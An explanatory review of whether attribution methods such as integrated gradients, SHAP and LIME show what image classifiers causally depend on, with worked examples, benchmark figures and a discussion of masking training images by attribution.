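# Do attribution methods find the evidence that image classifiers causally rely on?

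## What would it mean for an attribution map to show causal evidence?

Attribution methods score the parts of an image by their importance to an image classifier's output. An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes in a photograph and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a collection of labelled photographs. The resulting rule for turning pixels into scores is too long for anyone to read, and attribution methods are meant to show what it depends on. Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, three of the best known, each take one classifier and one image and return a number for every pixel or region. These numbers form an attribution map, which software usually displays as a heat map over the photograph.

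A radiologist may use an attribution map to check whether a classifier's cancer diagnosis rests on tissue that she would also consider cancerous. An engineer may use one to check whether a classifier relies on a photographer's watermark that gives away the answer. Some engineers also use the maps to hide parts of training images, so an error in the map can change what the next classifier learns. In each case, the reader takes a high score as a sign that the region is causally relevant, but "causally relevant" has at least three meanings.

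Let x be the input image and f(x) the classifier's score for the label of interest. A mask m assigns 1 to each visible pixel and 0 to each hidden pixel. A fill r, such as uniform grey or a blurred copy of the image, replaces the hidden pixels. The masked image is m·x + (1 − m)·r, computed pixel by pixel. If f(x) is 0.95 for a photograph of a cow and the score falls to 0.30 when grey covers the cow's head, the output depended on the head, at least compared with grey.

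### Three questions about one region

A hypothetical training set contains 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. The cows stand on grass in 450 photographs and on sand in 50, while the camels stand on grass in 50 and on sand in 450. A classifier trained on this set labels a new photograph "cow", and the heat map for that prediction is brightest over the grass.

Anyone with access to this classifier can test whether its output changes with the grass by replacing the grass and comparing the two scores. The result holds only for this classifier. A second network with the same training accuracy might rely on the animal's outline and return the same score regardless of the ground.

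The grass carries information about the label, since the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right for 900 of the 1,000 images. This is a fact about the photographs that can be established before anyone trains a network.

The grass is not part of what makes the label true, so it does not stay predictive when the setting changes. If a photographer collects new images with half of each species on grass, the grass rule does no better than chance, while the shape of the animal predicts the label as well as before. Grass is therefore a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not where the classifier is later used.

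In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) reported the labels that a recognition system of the time gave to three photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the leading labels were "no person", "water" and "beach", and none named an animal. For the third photograph, the closest label was "mammal". The review *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) made the cow its standard example of how a regularity of nature (cattle graze on grass) becomes an unintended but successful strategy. Researchers still study the problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) places 33 object classes against generated backgrounds of water, snow, forest, desert and interiors to separate reliance on the object from reliance on its surroundings in CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions.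 In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained cat-and-dog classifiers on photographs with planted watermarks, and the classifiers did worse once the watermark no longer went with the animal.

Background can be useful evidence as well as misleading, and *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives examples of both. The people standing next to a dog may be the only way to tell whose dog it is, and surroundings help identify a bear whose facial markings are partly out of view. But in a photograph of a cheetah taken after a snowfall in South Africa, the snow wrongly suggests a snow leopard. A claim that evidence "stays predictive" therefore needs to specify the range of settings in which it does. The two halves of the third question can also have different answers, since a dog's owners are not part of what makes it that particular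 dog but may reliably identify it for years.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives formal statistical counterparts to these questions by defining several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. A feature is functionally irrelevant if f does not vary with it, statistically irrelevant if it is independent of the label, and causally irrelevant if setting it to a different value would not change the label's distribution. In the paper's analysis, integrated gradients targets only functional relevance, because it is calculated from f, the image and a reference input (the baseline), without information about how the data were generated.

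Their causal definition needs care when the features are pixels. Painting over the cow in a photograph does not change the animal that was photographed, so the definition, read strictly, makes every pixel causally irrelevant to the true label. The animal causes the pixels, not the reverse, which is why *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes classification as anti-causal learning. For images, then, the third question has to be about what a region depicts.

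### Used without being informative

A well-trained classifier can use a region that is not informative. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) starts from a two-line calculation that shows this.

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the image have two features:

x₁ = y + n  
x₂ = n

where n is noise that has nothing to do with y. One can picture x₁ as the brightness of an animal's coat, which depends on the species and on the light, and x₂ as the brightness of a wall behind it, which depends on the light alone. The best predictor is the difference, because x₁ − x₂ = y + n − n = y. It is never wrong.

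If an image has y = +1 and n = 3, then x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and the output is 1. Changing x₂ to 5 while leaving x₁ alone makes the output −1 and flips the predicted label, so the classifier uses x₂. Yet x₂ by itself is pure noise, and a classifier given only x₂ would be right half the time. Subtracting x₂ helps because it removes the noise from x₁. If n follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of x₁ alone gives the right label in about 69 per cent of cases, and subtracting x₂ raises that to 100 per cent.

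A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor, and it can have a large weight. In Wilming and colleagues' fuller version, each feature has its own noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear predictor then gives x₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of x₁. This is zero when c = 0, but when c = 0.8, s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, the uninformative feature gets 3.2 times the weight of the informative one in magnitude. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that lighting, weather and objects in front of the target could all be suppressors in photographs.

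A feature that carries no information about y on its own can still improve a prediction once another feature is known. For example, given x₁ = 4, a value of x₂ = 3 means that y is +1, and x₂ = 5 means that y is −1. Raskutti and colleagues therefore distinguish a feature's marginal relevance, which concerns the feature alone, from its conditional relevance, which concerns what it adds to all the others. A suppressor has only conditional relevance, so anyone who asks whether an image region is informative has to say whether the rest of the image is available.

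Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should give x₂ a high score. Haufe and colleagues say a feature must be associated with the label to count as important, because a doctor who sees a high score on a suppressor will take it for a symptom. But the classifier's output flips when x₂ changes, so a map that left x₂ out would misdescribe the classifier. If the map is meant to show what the classifier uses, it should include x₂, and the mistake is to read the same map as a list of informative regions.

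A feature can predict a model's output without affecting it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The average output is ½, but anyone who observes x₂ = 1 can infer that the output is 1. Setting x₂ to 1 while x₁ varies as usual leaves the average at ½, because f does not depend on x₂. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws the same distinction between forcing a feature to take its baseline value and observing its actual value.

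The choice between observing and forcing also affects attributions on real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data from 25,535 people, leaving body mass index out of the inputs. Attributions based on observing still credited body mass index, because it correlates with waist size and other inputs that the model did have, while attributions based on forcing gave it no credit. Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Forcing suits a loan applicant who wants to change one bank's decision, while observing suits a biologist who is looking for genes and has no interest in the particular model.

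### Sufficient regions, necessary regions and redundancy

Even the first question, about use alone, has more than one form. A region is sufficient if it produces the original prediction when shown alone, with fill everywhere else. It is necessary if the prediction changes when the region is removed and everything else stays. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, express both through the mask: start with every pixel hidden and switch the region on, or start with every pixel visible and switch it off. (Their formal definitions also require that no smaller region would do.)

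Suppose a classifier returns "cow" whenever an image contains a cow's head or hindquarters. In a photograph that shows both, either region is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If the classifier required both, each would be necessary but not sufficient on its own. The first case is called redundancy, and hiding one region at a time does not reveal it, because the classifier still returns "cow" each time even though its output depends on both regions.

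Raskutti and colleagues illustrate redundancy with a simple function. Let x₁ and x₂ be identical in the data and let f = ½x₁ + ½x₂. Removing either feature would lose no information, yet f uses both. For example, f(0, 0) is 0 and f(2, 0) is 1. In their simulation with pairs of nearly identical features, integrated gradients credited both members of a pair, while a procedure that drops one feature, refits the model and measures the loss in accuracy gave little credit to either.

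Image classifiers behave similarly. Jha and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank the pixels of handwritten digits and ordinary photographs, then masked the highest-ranking ones. Normal images tended to keep their label, while images that an attacker had altered to cause a mistake tended to lose it. They called the set of masked versions an image's "causal neighborhood", a name that fits only in the first of the three senses. Redundancy could naturally explain why normal images kept their label, but so could a poor ranking of the pixels.

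Sufficiency is a weaker property than the word suggests. A region that is sufficient for a label produces it in one masked image, but may do so with low confidence, and may not produce it when more pixels are visible. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a ResNet50, a widely used network, labels a photograph "wash basin" with a confidence of 0.6, while a small patch of the photograph alone gets the same label with a confidence of 0.04. In another, a patch is sufficient for "ladybug", but when between 10 and 20 more pixels of the same photograph become visible, the network labels the image as a species of newt.

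### What changing the input can settle

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution map reflects what the classifier's output depends on. For example, if a classifier identifies cows by the grass around them, a map that marks the cow instead of the grass is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible. Researchers agree on little beyond this general idea. Wilming and colleagues call faithfulness "not a well-defined concept" because researchers measure it with different procedures, some of which are tied to particular attribution methods.

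Faithfulness concerns what the classifier uses, so the natural way to check it is to change part of the input and watch the output. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that somebody plugs into the algorithm. The two normally coincide, but editing a photo of a field changes only the numbers and leaves the field as green as before. Because the inputs cause the output, the result is causal knowledge in the full sense, but only about what they call a "technical input / output system". It doesn't establish how grass, cows and labels are related outside the computer.

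The suppressor shows how far the two can diverge. Editing x₂ alone changes the output, as in the calculation above. Dimming the real lamp changes n, which shifts x₁ and x₂ by the same amount and leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged. Haufe and colleagues stress, for an equivalent example, that the model is built to be unaffected by the nuisance in the world and achieves this by being sensitive to x₂ in the input. Two people testing whether the classifier depends on the lighting could therefore report opposite findings if one edited x₂ in the file and the other dimmed the lamp.

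No number of edits can show whether the classifier is right to use a region, because the outcome of an edit depends on f, the image and the fill, not on how the features relate to the label in the data. Suppose a second data set has x₁ = y + e₁ and x₂ = −y + e₂, with independent and equally strong normal noise in each. The best linear predictor is again proportional to x₁ − x₂, but x₂ is now informative in its own right, whereas in the first data set the classifier used it to cancel noise. If the function and the values of x₁ and x₂ are the same, every edit has the same result in both cases.

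Judging whether a classifier should rely on a region requires photographs taken in other settings, or knowledge of how the images and labels came about. It also matters why the classifier relies on the region. Clark and colleagues note that reliance on an unstable association can hurt a classifier in new settings, whereas suppression often helps it. Masking the grass in the training photographs removes a shortcut, but masking the wall removes the means of correcting for the light, and in the worked example accuracy falls from 100 per cent to 69. A faithful attribution map would mark both regions as important without showing which one to mask.

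## How do integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME score an image, and why do they disagree?

Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all score the parts of an image by measuring how the classifier responds to altered copies of it, but they alter the image differently. Integrated gradients fades the whole picture in from a blank one and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. LIME and most versions of SHAP cover random sets of regions and use the resulting classifier scores to work out how much each region adds. A classifier may respond differently to a dim picture than to a partly covered one, so the methods can return different maps for the same prediction even when every calculation is correct.

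### Integrated gradients

The gradient of f with respect to a pixel is the rate at which f changes as that pixel alone gets brighter. The oldest attribution method of this family, plain gradients, uses this rate as the pixel's score. The method fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example equivalent to f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is zero because a small change in x doesn't affect the output, but reducing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

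Integrated gradients, which they introduced, collects gradients along a whole series of images. The user chooses a baseline x′, the reference image that stands for "nothing there", and the method moves in a straight line from x′ to the photograph x. With a black baseline, the images on this line are copies of the photograph at every brightness from black to full. The score of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

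The integral is the pixel's average gradient along the line, and the factor in front of it is how much the pixel's value changes along that line. In the example with one input and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output.

However many pixels the image has, their scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If a photograph gets 0.95 for "cow" and the black image gets 0.02, the pixel scores sum to 0.93, and some may be negative. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores inside them. Software approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the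 total within 5 per cent of f(x) − f(x′), and they advise users to check the total and add points if it is off.

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) also gives a score of zero to any pixel that already has the baseline's colour, whatever its gradient. With a black baseline, the pure black patches of a black-and-white cow score zero, even if the classifier depends on the pattern of the coat. With a white baseline, the black patches can score again, but the pure white ones score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that carries no signal and to which the classifier gives a near-zero score. They note that a black image and an image of random noise both qualify, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. The term "zero baseline" is ambiguous, because many networks subtract the average colour of the training images from every input, and a zero after that step is a mid-tone.

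Grad-CAM, which later experiments often use, works with the coarse feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer instead of pixels. It weights each feature map by the gradient of the label's score, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a smooth map that highlights fairly large areas.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a way to approximate a complicated classifier near one input with a model simple enough to interpret. LIME only has to run the classifier on new images, so it doesn't need gradients.

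For an image, a segmentation algorithm first divides the picture into M superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME then draws random masks. Each mask z has one entry per superpixel instead of one per pixel. The classifier scores each masked image, and LIME gives each image a proximity weight

π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

where D is the distance between the masked image and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The last step fits a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M to the classifier's scores by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors. The coefficient wⱼ becomes the attribution score of every pixel in superpixel j.

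Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many superpixels can have nonzero coefficients. In their image examples they kept ten, chosen by a preliminary regression that drives small coefficients to zero. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 masks. Fifty superpixels allow 2⁵⁰ masks, about a million billion, so LIME samples only a tiny fraction of them.

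A linear model of superpixels cannot express everything a classifier does. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of particular superpixels cannot explain the label. The linear model can also fit poorly if the effect of one region depends strongly on another. They suggest measuring its error on the masked images and showing that error to the user.

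### SHAP

SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are superpixels, and the earnings v(S) are the classifier's score when only the superpixels in the set S are visible. Imagine uncovering the superpixels one by one in a random order and crediting each with the change in the score at that moment. The Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

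φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of superpixels that excludes i, and the factorial fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In every order, the credits add up to the full image's score minus the fully covered image's score. The Shapley values average these credits over all orders, so they add up to the same difference.

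Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this rule and LIME into one framework, which covers all methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from features that are present or absent. They proved that within this class only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once: the contributions add up to the model's output, a feature that is missing from the input gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. LIME's usual weights break the first condition, the third or both.

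The formula doesn't specify what a hidden superpixel looks like. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the visible features, which is the observing approach from the discussion of body mass index. To make v(S) feasible to calculate, they suggest treating the hidden features as independent of the visible ones, then replacing them with their average. On images, this amounts to forcing hidden superpixels to take a fixed fill, as LIME does. The fill varies even within LIME, since Ribeiro and colleagues describe greyed-out superpixels while Lundberg and Lee describe an average of neighbouring pixels.

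Exact Shapley values for M superpixels require 2^M masked images. KernelSHAP avoids this by sampling masks and fitting a linear model, just as LIME does, but with the weight

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where s is the number of visible superpixels and C(M, s) is the number of masks that show exactly s of them. The weight is infinite for s = 0 and s = M, which forces the fitted model to match the classifier on the fully covered and the fully visible image. It is also symmetric: with 50 superpixels, a mask that shows only one counts as much as a mask that hides only one. LIME gives much more weight to the mask that hides only one, because the result looks more like the original. A LIME map and a KernelSHAP map can therefore come from the same superpixels, the same masks and the same fill, and still differ.

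Gradient SHAP instead estimates integrated gradients averaged over a collection of baseline images, often training images. It draws a baseline x′ at random from the collection, picks a random point on the line between x′ and x, and multiplies the gradient at that point by (x − x′), pixel by pixel. It then averages the products over many draws. With only one baseline in the collection, it estimates ordinary integrated gradients, not the Shapley values of superpixels, so a result for "SHAP" is hard to interpret unless the experimenters name the version.

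One reason to use the gradient version is that it takes less computation. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, so uncovering them one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Grouping pixels into superpixels reduces the number of runs, but the result then depends on how the image is segmented.

### A worked example with three patches

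Take again the classifier that recognises a cow by its head or by its hindquarters. Patch 1 shows the head, and patches 2 and 3 each show half of the hindquarters, which the classifier recognises only when both halves are there. Let each xᵢ be the brightness of a patch, from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, and let the score for "cow" be

f = max(x₁, x₂x₃)

All three patches are at full brightness in the photograph, and the baseline and the fill are 0. The score is 1 for the photograph and 0 for the blank image.

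Integrated gradients brightens all patches together. At brightness α, the head contributes α and the hindquarters α². Since α² is smaller than α between 0 and 1, the output equals the head's contribution along the whole path. The gradient is therefore 1 for patch 1 and 0 for the others, which gives scores of (1, 0, 0).

A patch's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that patch is added, taken over the six possible orders of the three patches. Patch 1 raises the score from 0 to 1 in four of the orders. In the other two, patches 2 and 3 both come before patch 1, and whichever half of the hindquarters comes second raises the score instead. The Shapley values are therefore (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

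LIME fits its model to the eight possible masked images. The classifier returns 0 when no patch is visible, only patch 2 is visible or only patch 3 is visible, and 1 for the other five images. If all eight images have equal weight, each patch's coefficient is the average score with that patch visible minus the average with it hidden. For patch 1 this is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, and for patches 2 and 3 it is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4.

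| Method | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Total | Patches scoring at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Whether the disagreement matters depends on how an engineer turns scores into a mask. If the engineer kept every patch that scores at least 0.2, the mask would cover the whole cow under LIME but only the head under integrated gradients and SHAP. The three methods rank the patches in compatible orders, so a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring patch would produce the same mask each time.

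Every method ranks patch 1, the head, first, and integrated gradients assigns it the entire output. But deleting the head alone leaves the output at 1, because the hindquarters are still visible.

LIME's coefficients in this example also depend heavily on its proximity weights. If each additional hidden patch divides a masked image's weight by four, the coefficients become (0.36, 0.16, 0.16), and only the head now passes the threshold of 0.2. Concentrating the weight even more around the original image pushes all three coefficients towards zero, because removing any one patch from the full photograph doesn't change the classifier's output.

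KernelSHAP gives equal weight to the six masks that show one or two patches, just as LIME does when all its weights are equal. The whole gap between 3/4 and 2/3 for the head comes from KernelSHAP's requirement that the fitted model match the classifier's scores on the blank and full images. LIME's model has no such constraint, and it predicts a score of 1.25 for a photograph that the classifier scores at 1.

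### Why correct calculations give different answers

LIME and KernelSHAP use only images in which each patch is fully visible or fully hidden. A second classifier could take the fourth root of x₂x₃ before comparing it with x₁. The fourth root leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so both classifiers return the same scores on all eight masked images and have identical Shapley values and LIME coefficients. But at half brightness, the hindquarters contribute about 0.71 in the second classifier and the head contributes 0.5, so the output follows the hindquarters. This holds along the whole line from the baseline to the image, which changes the integrated gradients attribution from (1, 0, 0) to (0, ½, ½).

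Integrated gradients has the opposite limitation, because it uses only the images on its line. A third classifier, f = x₁, ignores the hindquarters but also gets (1, 0, 0). Deleting the head lowers this classifier's score from 1 to 0 but doesn't change the original classifier's score. Integrated gradients therefore returns the same map for a classifier that needs the head and one that doesn't.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, as ways of approximating the classifier around one image with a simpler model. The methods differ in which altered images they fit the simpler model to and in how they measure its error. On this account, disagreement between them need not mean that any method has malfunctioned.

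Mathematical proofs do not settle which set of scores is right. One theorem singles out integrated gradients and another singles out Shapley values. Both are correct, and they do not conflict because they compare different candidate methods. Sundararajan and colleagues show that among methods that follow one path from the baseline to the image, only the straight line that integrated gradients uses always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. But Janzing and colleagues note that averages over several paths can also do this, and a Shapley value is such an average, with one path for each order of uncovering the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reviews further theorems that lead to the straight line and concludes that each one assumes the class of methods and the path in advance.

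The scores in the three-patch example depend on the path. If patches 2 and 3 brighten fully before patch 1 begins to brighten, the scores are (0, ½, ½), which still add up to 1. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explains that replacing the straight line with any other path preserves completeness, so we can't tell from the total whether the path was a good one.

The two theorems share an origin in economics. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) equates integrated gradients with the Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing the cost of a joint project. That rule scales up everyone's demand together, whereas the original Shapley value adds participants one at a time, each with their full demand. For f = min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the Aumann–Shapley rule assigns the entire output to x₁,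 and the Shapley value assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

### How settings change a map

Each method's scores also change with the user's settings. Segmentation has a large effect because LIME and KernelSHAP give every pixel in a superpixel the same score. If the algorithm joins patches 2 and 3 of the example into one superpixel, with the same photograph and classifier, the head and the hindquarters each make the other redundant, and both get 1/2 from Shapley values and from LIME with equal weights. This raises the Shapley score for patches 2 and 3 from 1/6 to 1/2, so a threshold of 0.2 now keeps the whole cow.

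Segmentation algorithms group pixels by colour and position, regardless of what the classifier uses. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) gives Quick-Shift as LIME's default algorithm, but other researchers use different ones. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in an image can change the sizes of superpixels and therefore which areas LIME marks as relevant. Its remedy is to let users draw superpixels by hand, which introduces their own ideas about which objects are important. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares segmentation strategies for LIME on images of documents.

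*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) measured the effect of attribution methods' settings on 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It used two ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to resist small malicious changes to the image. One measure, the insertion test, starts from a blank image, restores pixels in order of attribution and records how quickly the classifier's score recovers. Changing the number of superpixels in LIME produced 130.5 times as much variation in the insertion score as changing the random seed, which determines the masks LIME draws.

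The ratio compares averages over all 1,735 photographs. Random differences between seeds largely cancel in these averages, while changing the number of superpixels can shift the scores of many images in the same direction. The ratio is good evidence that segmentation matters, but it does not show that the seed has no effect on individual maps. When Bansal and colleagues compared maps image by image, LIME maps from different seeds clearly differed, and maps made with 500 masks clearly differed from those made with 1,000. The maps did keep similar outlines, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the superpixel boundaries staying in place.

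Ribeiro and colleagues expected the proximity weights to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but a rough calculation suggests why it often isn't. With 1,000 equally weighted masks that each hide about half of 50 superpixels, each coefficient compares about 500 images with another 500. If the classifier's scores scatter around the fitted model with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of a coefficient is 0.3 × √(2/500), or about 0.019. That is as large as the average coefficient when a total score of 0.95 is spread over the 50 superpixels. The few strongest superpixels will usually stand out, but the order of the rest is mostly chance, so a mask that keeps the top half of the ranking will change from run to run. Halving the standard error requires four times as many masks.

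Shapley value estimates are worse when the sampled masks produce mostly high or mostly low scores for the predicted label. Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025) observed that random masks often do this. For example, if a large cow remains recognisable under almost every mask, the few images in which the score drops provide most of the information. Their method, *SALVAGE*, estimates Shapley values for image patches and uses the current attribution scores to choose new masks, aiming for a more even mixture of high and low scores.

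Integrated gradients uses no superpixels and, with a fixed baseline, no random seed, but changing the baseline can completely change its map. In the three-patch example, a baseline of (1, 0, 0) already contains the head. The classifier gives both the baseline and the photograph a score of 1, so there is no difference to distribute, and every patch scores zero. Requiring a baseline that the classifier scores near zero rules this case out, but still allows black, white, noise and many other images, each of which hides different pixels.

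Averaging over several baselines, as Gradient SHAP does, makes a map depend less on any one of them, but it can also make the maps of different classifiers look more alike. Bansal and colleagues averaged integrated gradients over up to 100 trials, each with its own baseline. As the number of trials grew, the maps for an ordinary ResNet-50 became more like those for its attack-resistant version, which were made by multiplying the gradient by the input. Averaging makes a map smoother and easier to read, but that is not evidence that the map describes the right network.

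### Benchmarks on current image classifiers

More recent measurements also show large gaps between methods. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) applies eleven methods to three kinds of network. The methods include integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, but not LIME or SHAP. The study uses both the insertion test and the deletion test, which removes pixels from the full image, starting with those with the highest attribution. A good ranking should give a high average score on insertion and a low one on deletion.

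For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the eleven methods, 0.630, but the worst deletion score, 0.165. Integrated gradients scored 0.320 on insertion and 0.055 on deletion. Guided IG, which follows a different path from the baseline to the image, had the best deletion score, 0.038, but came seventh on insertion. The ranking also changed with the dataset. For a ResNet-50 on BloodMNIST, a set of small images of blood cells, Grad-CAM came last on both tests.

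Variants of integrated gradients also had very different insertion scores on the ImageNet photographs. Blur IG, which starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it, scored 0.259. Averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of the image scored 0.501, and integrating along random directions scored 0.149. Scores for individual photographs varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.2, but averaging over 5,000 photographs reduces the uncertainty in each average to about 0.003, so the differences are too large to be sampling error.

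Two methods that ranked the pixels of every image identically would get identical scores on these tests, so methods with different scores must produce different maps. The size of the gap does not measure how much two maps overlap. Methods with equal scores could still highlight different regions, particularly in images with redundant evidence, so an engineer who plans to mask images by attribution would need to compare the masks directly.

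Benchmarks can also rank the same methods in opposite orders. The 2026 benchmark tested a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, on ImageNet. Grad-CAM got an insertion score of 0.525 and plain gradients got 0.257. Naouar and colleagues tested a vision transformer on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They masked patches in order of attribution and computed a score for which higher is better. Plain gradients got 27.7 and Grad-CAM got −1.9. Naouar and colleagues used a different test and had also fine-tuned their classifier on masked images, so a method's rank on one network is weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

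## How is an attribution map used to mask training images?

To mask training images by attribution, an engineer usually trains a classifier on the original images, computes an attribution map for each one, chooses a threshold that turns the map into a mask, replaces the hidden pixels with a fill, and trains again on the edited images with the original labels. Retraining changes the classifier instead of only testing it.

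Engineers use attribution maps to mask training images in two opposite ways. Some hide the regions with the highest scores, so that the network has to find other evidence for the label. Others hide the pixels with the lowest scores and train the network to return the same output without them. If a map gives a cow higher scores than the grass behind it, the first method hides the cow and the second hides the grass.

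### Hiding the highest-scoring regions

In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) describe a simple version of the first approach. They train a network normally and compute one map per training image with a variant of Grad-CAM. They then zero out every location in the image whose score is more than two standard deviations above that image's mean. They train the same network on the masked images for one epoch (a single pass through the training set) at a low learning rate. With more epochs or a higher rate, the network lost the features it had learned first.

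Each map explains the class with the highest score, which is not always the true label. If the network mistakes a cow on sand for a camel, a map for "camel" highlights the sand, and hiding the sand removes the misleading evidence. A map for "cow" would highlight the animal, and hiding the animal would leave a picture of sand labelled "cow". The choice of class affects few images, because a fully trained network labels most of its training set correctly, but the images it mislabels are often those where a shortcut, such as the background, suggests the wrong class.

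Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues support the method with a short proof. If training always finds the simplest function that fits the data, and the second network also fits the original images, then the second network is at least as complex as the first. The proof does not show what any extra complexity is for. The second network could use it to detect the animal's shape or a second shortcut.

Both outcomes appear in their experiments with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high digits (5 to 9). They planted a small blue square in the corner of 99 per cent of the low-digit training images and 1 per cent of the high-digit ones, then tested on images in which only the high digits had the square. MaskTune got 98.3 per cent right. Masking a randomly placed window instead gave 59.1 per cent, so the position of the mask mattered.

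With two planted patches instead of one, an ordinary network's accuracy was 18.6 per cent. One round of masking raised it only to 24.7 per cent, presumably because the network switched from one patch to the other. Adding masks from a second round of maps to the first masks raised accuracy to 97.0 per cent. Replacing the first masks with the second gave 30.7 per cent, since this could uncover the first patch again.

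Results on photographs were more mixed. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can use gender as a stand-in for hair colour. The usual measure of such reliance is worst-group accuracy, which here is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report 78.0 per cent for MaskTune, compared with a published figure of 47.2 for ordinary training and 55.0 for the best other method that used no group labels. MaskTune's average accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training, at 91.3 per cent compared with 95.6.

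Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and most training images pair land birds with land and waterbirds with water. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues first removed images with extra birds in the background and corrected mislabelled species. On the cleaned data, MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy from 80.8 per cent, the score for ordinary training, to 86.4 per cent. Group DRO, which requires a group label for every training image, reached 89.3 per cent. Ordinary training had scored 60 per cent in earlier work on the uncorrected images, so cleaning the data appears to have helped more than masking did.

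The Background Challenge moves objects from ImageNet photographs onto other backgrounds. On its random backgrounds, MaskTune raised accuracy from 75.6 to 78.6 per cent, while a competing method reached 81.1 per cent.

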